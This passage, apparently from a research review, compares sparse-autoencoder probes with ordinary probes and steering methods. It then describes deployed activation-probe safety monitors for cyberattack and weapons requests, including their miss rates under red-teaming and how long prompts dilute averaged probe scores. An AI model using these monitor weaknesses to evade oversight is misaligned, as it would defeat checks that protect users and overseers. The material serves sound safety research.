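Overall, sparse probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for them on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the sparse probes won 19.6% of the time, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighted average, the sparse probes won only 8.7% of the time, so more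 than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

The features helped the researchers find faults in the data. One feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the mislabelling, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples, even though both had learned from the faulty labels.

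These results are strong evidence against building a dictionary just to detect one known property, especially since the comparison used published dictionaries and didn't count the resources used to train them. They are weaker evidence against using a dictionary for exploration, because an ordinary probe gives one direction for the property it was trained on, while a dictionary gives many smaller features to examine, often with descriptions already attached.

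### Steering, and why studies disagree

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output moves towards a chosen concept, such as baseball. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, sparse autoencoders performed worse at this than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was mainly because people had chosen and labelled the autoencoders' features poorly.

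They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts by topic. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted that tag well. After filtering out rare tags and features unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches. They then chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark had used one strength for all of them.

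GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

so an answer that fails completely on any one of them scores zero. With tags from several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. Most runs took less than 24 hours on one H100 machine.

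This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favours the new method. LoRA was scored on the original benchmark's concepts, while the new method was scored only on concepts for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might have too. The experiment shows that dictionaries contain good steering features for some concepts, and that the earlier labels made many of them hard to find. A dictionary may still have no suitable feature for a particular concept.

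In another benchmark from 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues reported that the simpler method, a direction calculated from the difference between average activations, scored 84.5 at controlling a model's output language, while a direction calculated from sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, partly because sparse autoencoders were available for only some of them, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

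In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about usefulness to differences in what studies compare:

- **The goal.** One study improved multilingual search by removing features for the language of a text, while another strengthened such features to control which language a model wrote in.
- **The baseline.** Some favourable classification results compared sparse probes with ordinary probes on the last token only. The survey warns that this can't explain every difference between studies, because their models, features and classifiers also differed.
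- **The information available.** One method repaired wrong answers by adjusting features towards the correct answer, which it already had. It can't be compared fairly with a method that has to detect the error itself.
- **The prompt.** In one study of sentiment, the same kind of intervention raised the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. The second template had started at 86 out of 100, so there was less room to improve.

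This account gives a convincing reason not to pool the results, but few studies have varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is still unclear how much of the disagreement each factor explains.

### Probes in deployed systems

Cheap probes have meanwhile gone into commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed monitors that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. Their best probes came close to a separate language model reading the same prompt, at less than 1/10,000 of the cost, but the simplest linear probe did not:

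| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 21% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 2.38% | 1% | 36% |
| Improved probe with short training prompts | 2.64% | 3% | 42% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99% | 48% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even with many missed attacks.

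The simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average. The improved probe scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. This can cause false alarms in long prompts, because they contain more windows that could score high by mistake. Another design that took a maximum flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

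Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. Better design therefore saved a lot of computing, though finding it took skilled researchers. Cybersecurity experts also had to label many of the examples.

Combining a probe with a language model can work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts for which the probe's scores were uncertain. This produced a lower error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

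Anthropic has a similar system for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system used 40 times less computing than having a language model check every exchange. Two-stage screening, newer models and other optimisations had already cut computing by a factor of 5.4, so adding the probes accounts for a further factor of about eight. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

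Smaller tests had similar outcomes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary results in which activation probes outperformed much larger language models at recognising harmful prompts in a public dataset.

A probe that scores well on a test set can still be a poor alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work showing that a monitor can reach an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. It also cites a monitor that scored 0.94 but could make an agent less successful when its warnings triggered an intervention. Updating the model can make a monitor out of date, which means testing it again and perhaps retraining it.

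### Matching the method to the task

A well-tuned probe is the place to start when the property is already known. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend giving it the same number of labels as any sparse-autoencoder method it is compared with. For steering, they recommend trying a direction taken straight from the activations before training a dictionary. A test of whether someone could extract a private attribute should also include probes more powerful than linear ones, which may miss it.

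Researchers can't label examples of an unknown property until they have some idea of what it is. Lenses and published dictionaries take the fewest resources to search. A natural language autoencoder makes more sense when a few puzzling transcripts matter a great deal, or when one already exists for the model. Once researchers find a candidate property in its descriptions, they can collect examples and train a probe to check all traffic for it. Generating written descriptions for all traffic would take far too much compute.

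Comparing layers calls for the same labels and the same kind of probe at each one, preferably measuring description length as well as accuracy. For 32 layers, that is equivalent to training about 64 probes. Natural language autoencoders would need separate training for each layer, and their descriptions can't be compared on a common scale. Mutual information provides such a scale, but it can't separate layers that keep every input distinct. An attribution graph is worth the effort if the question is how one layer's contents produce the next layer's, because probe scores leave out the steps between layers.
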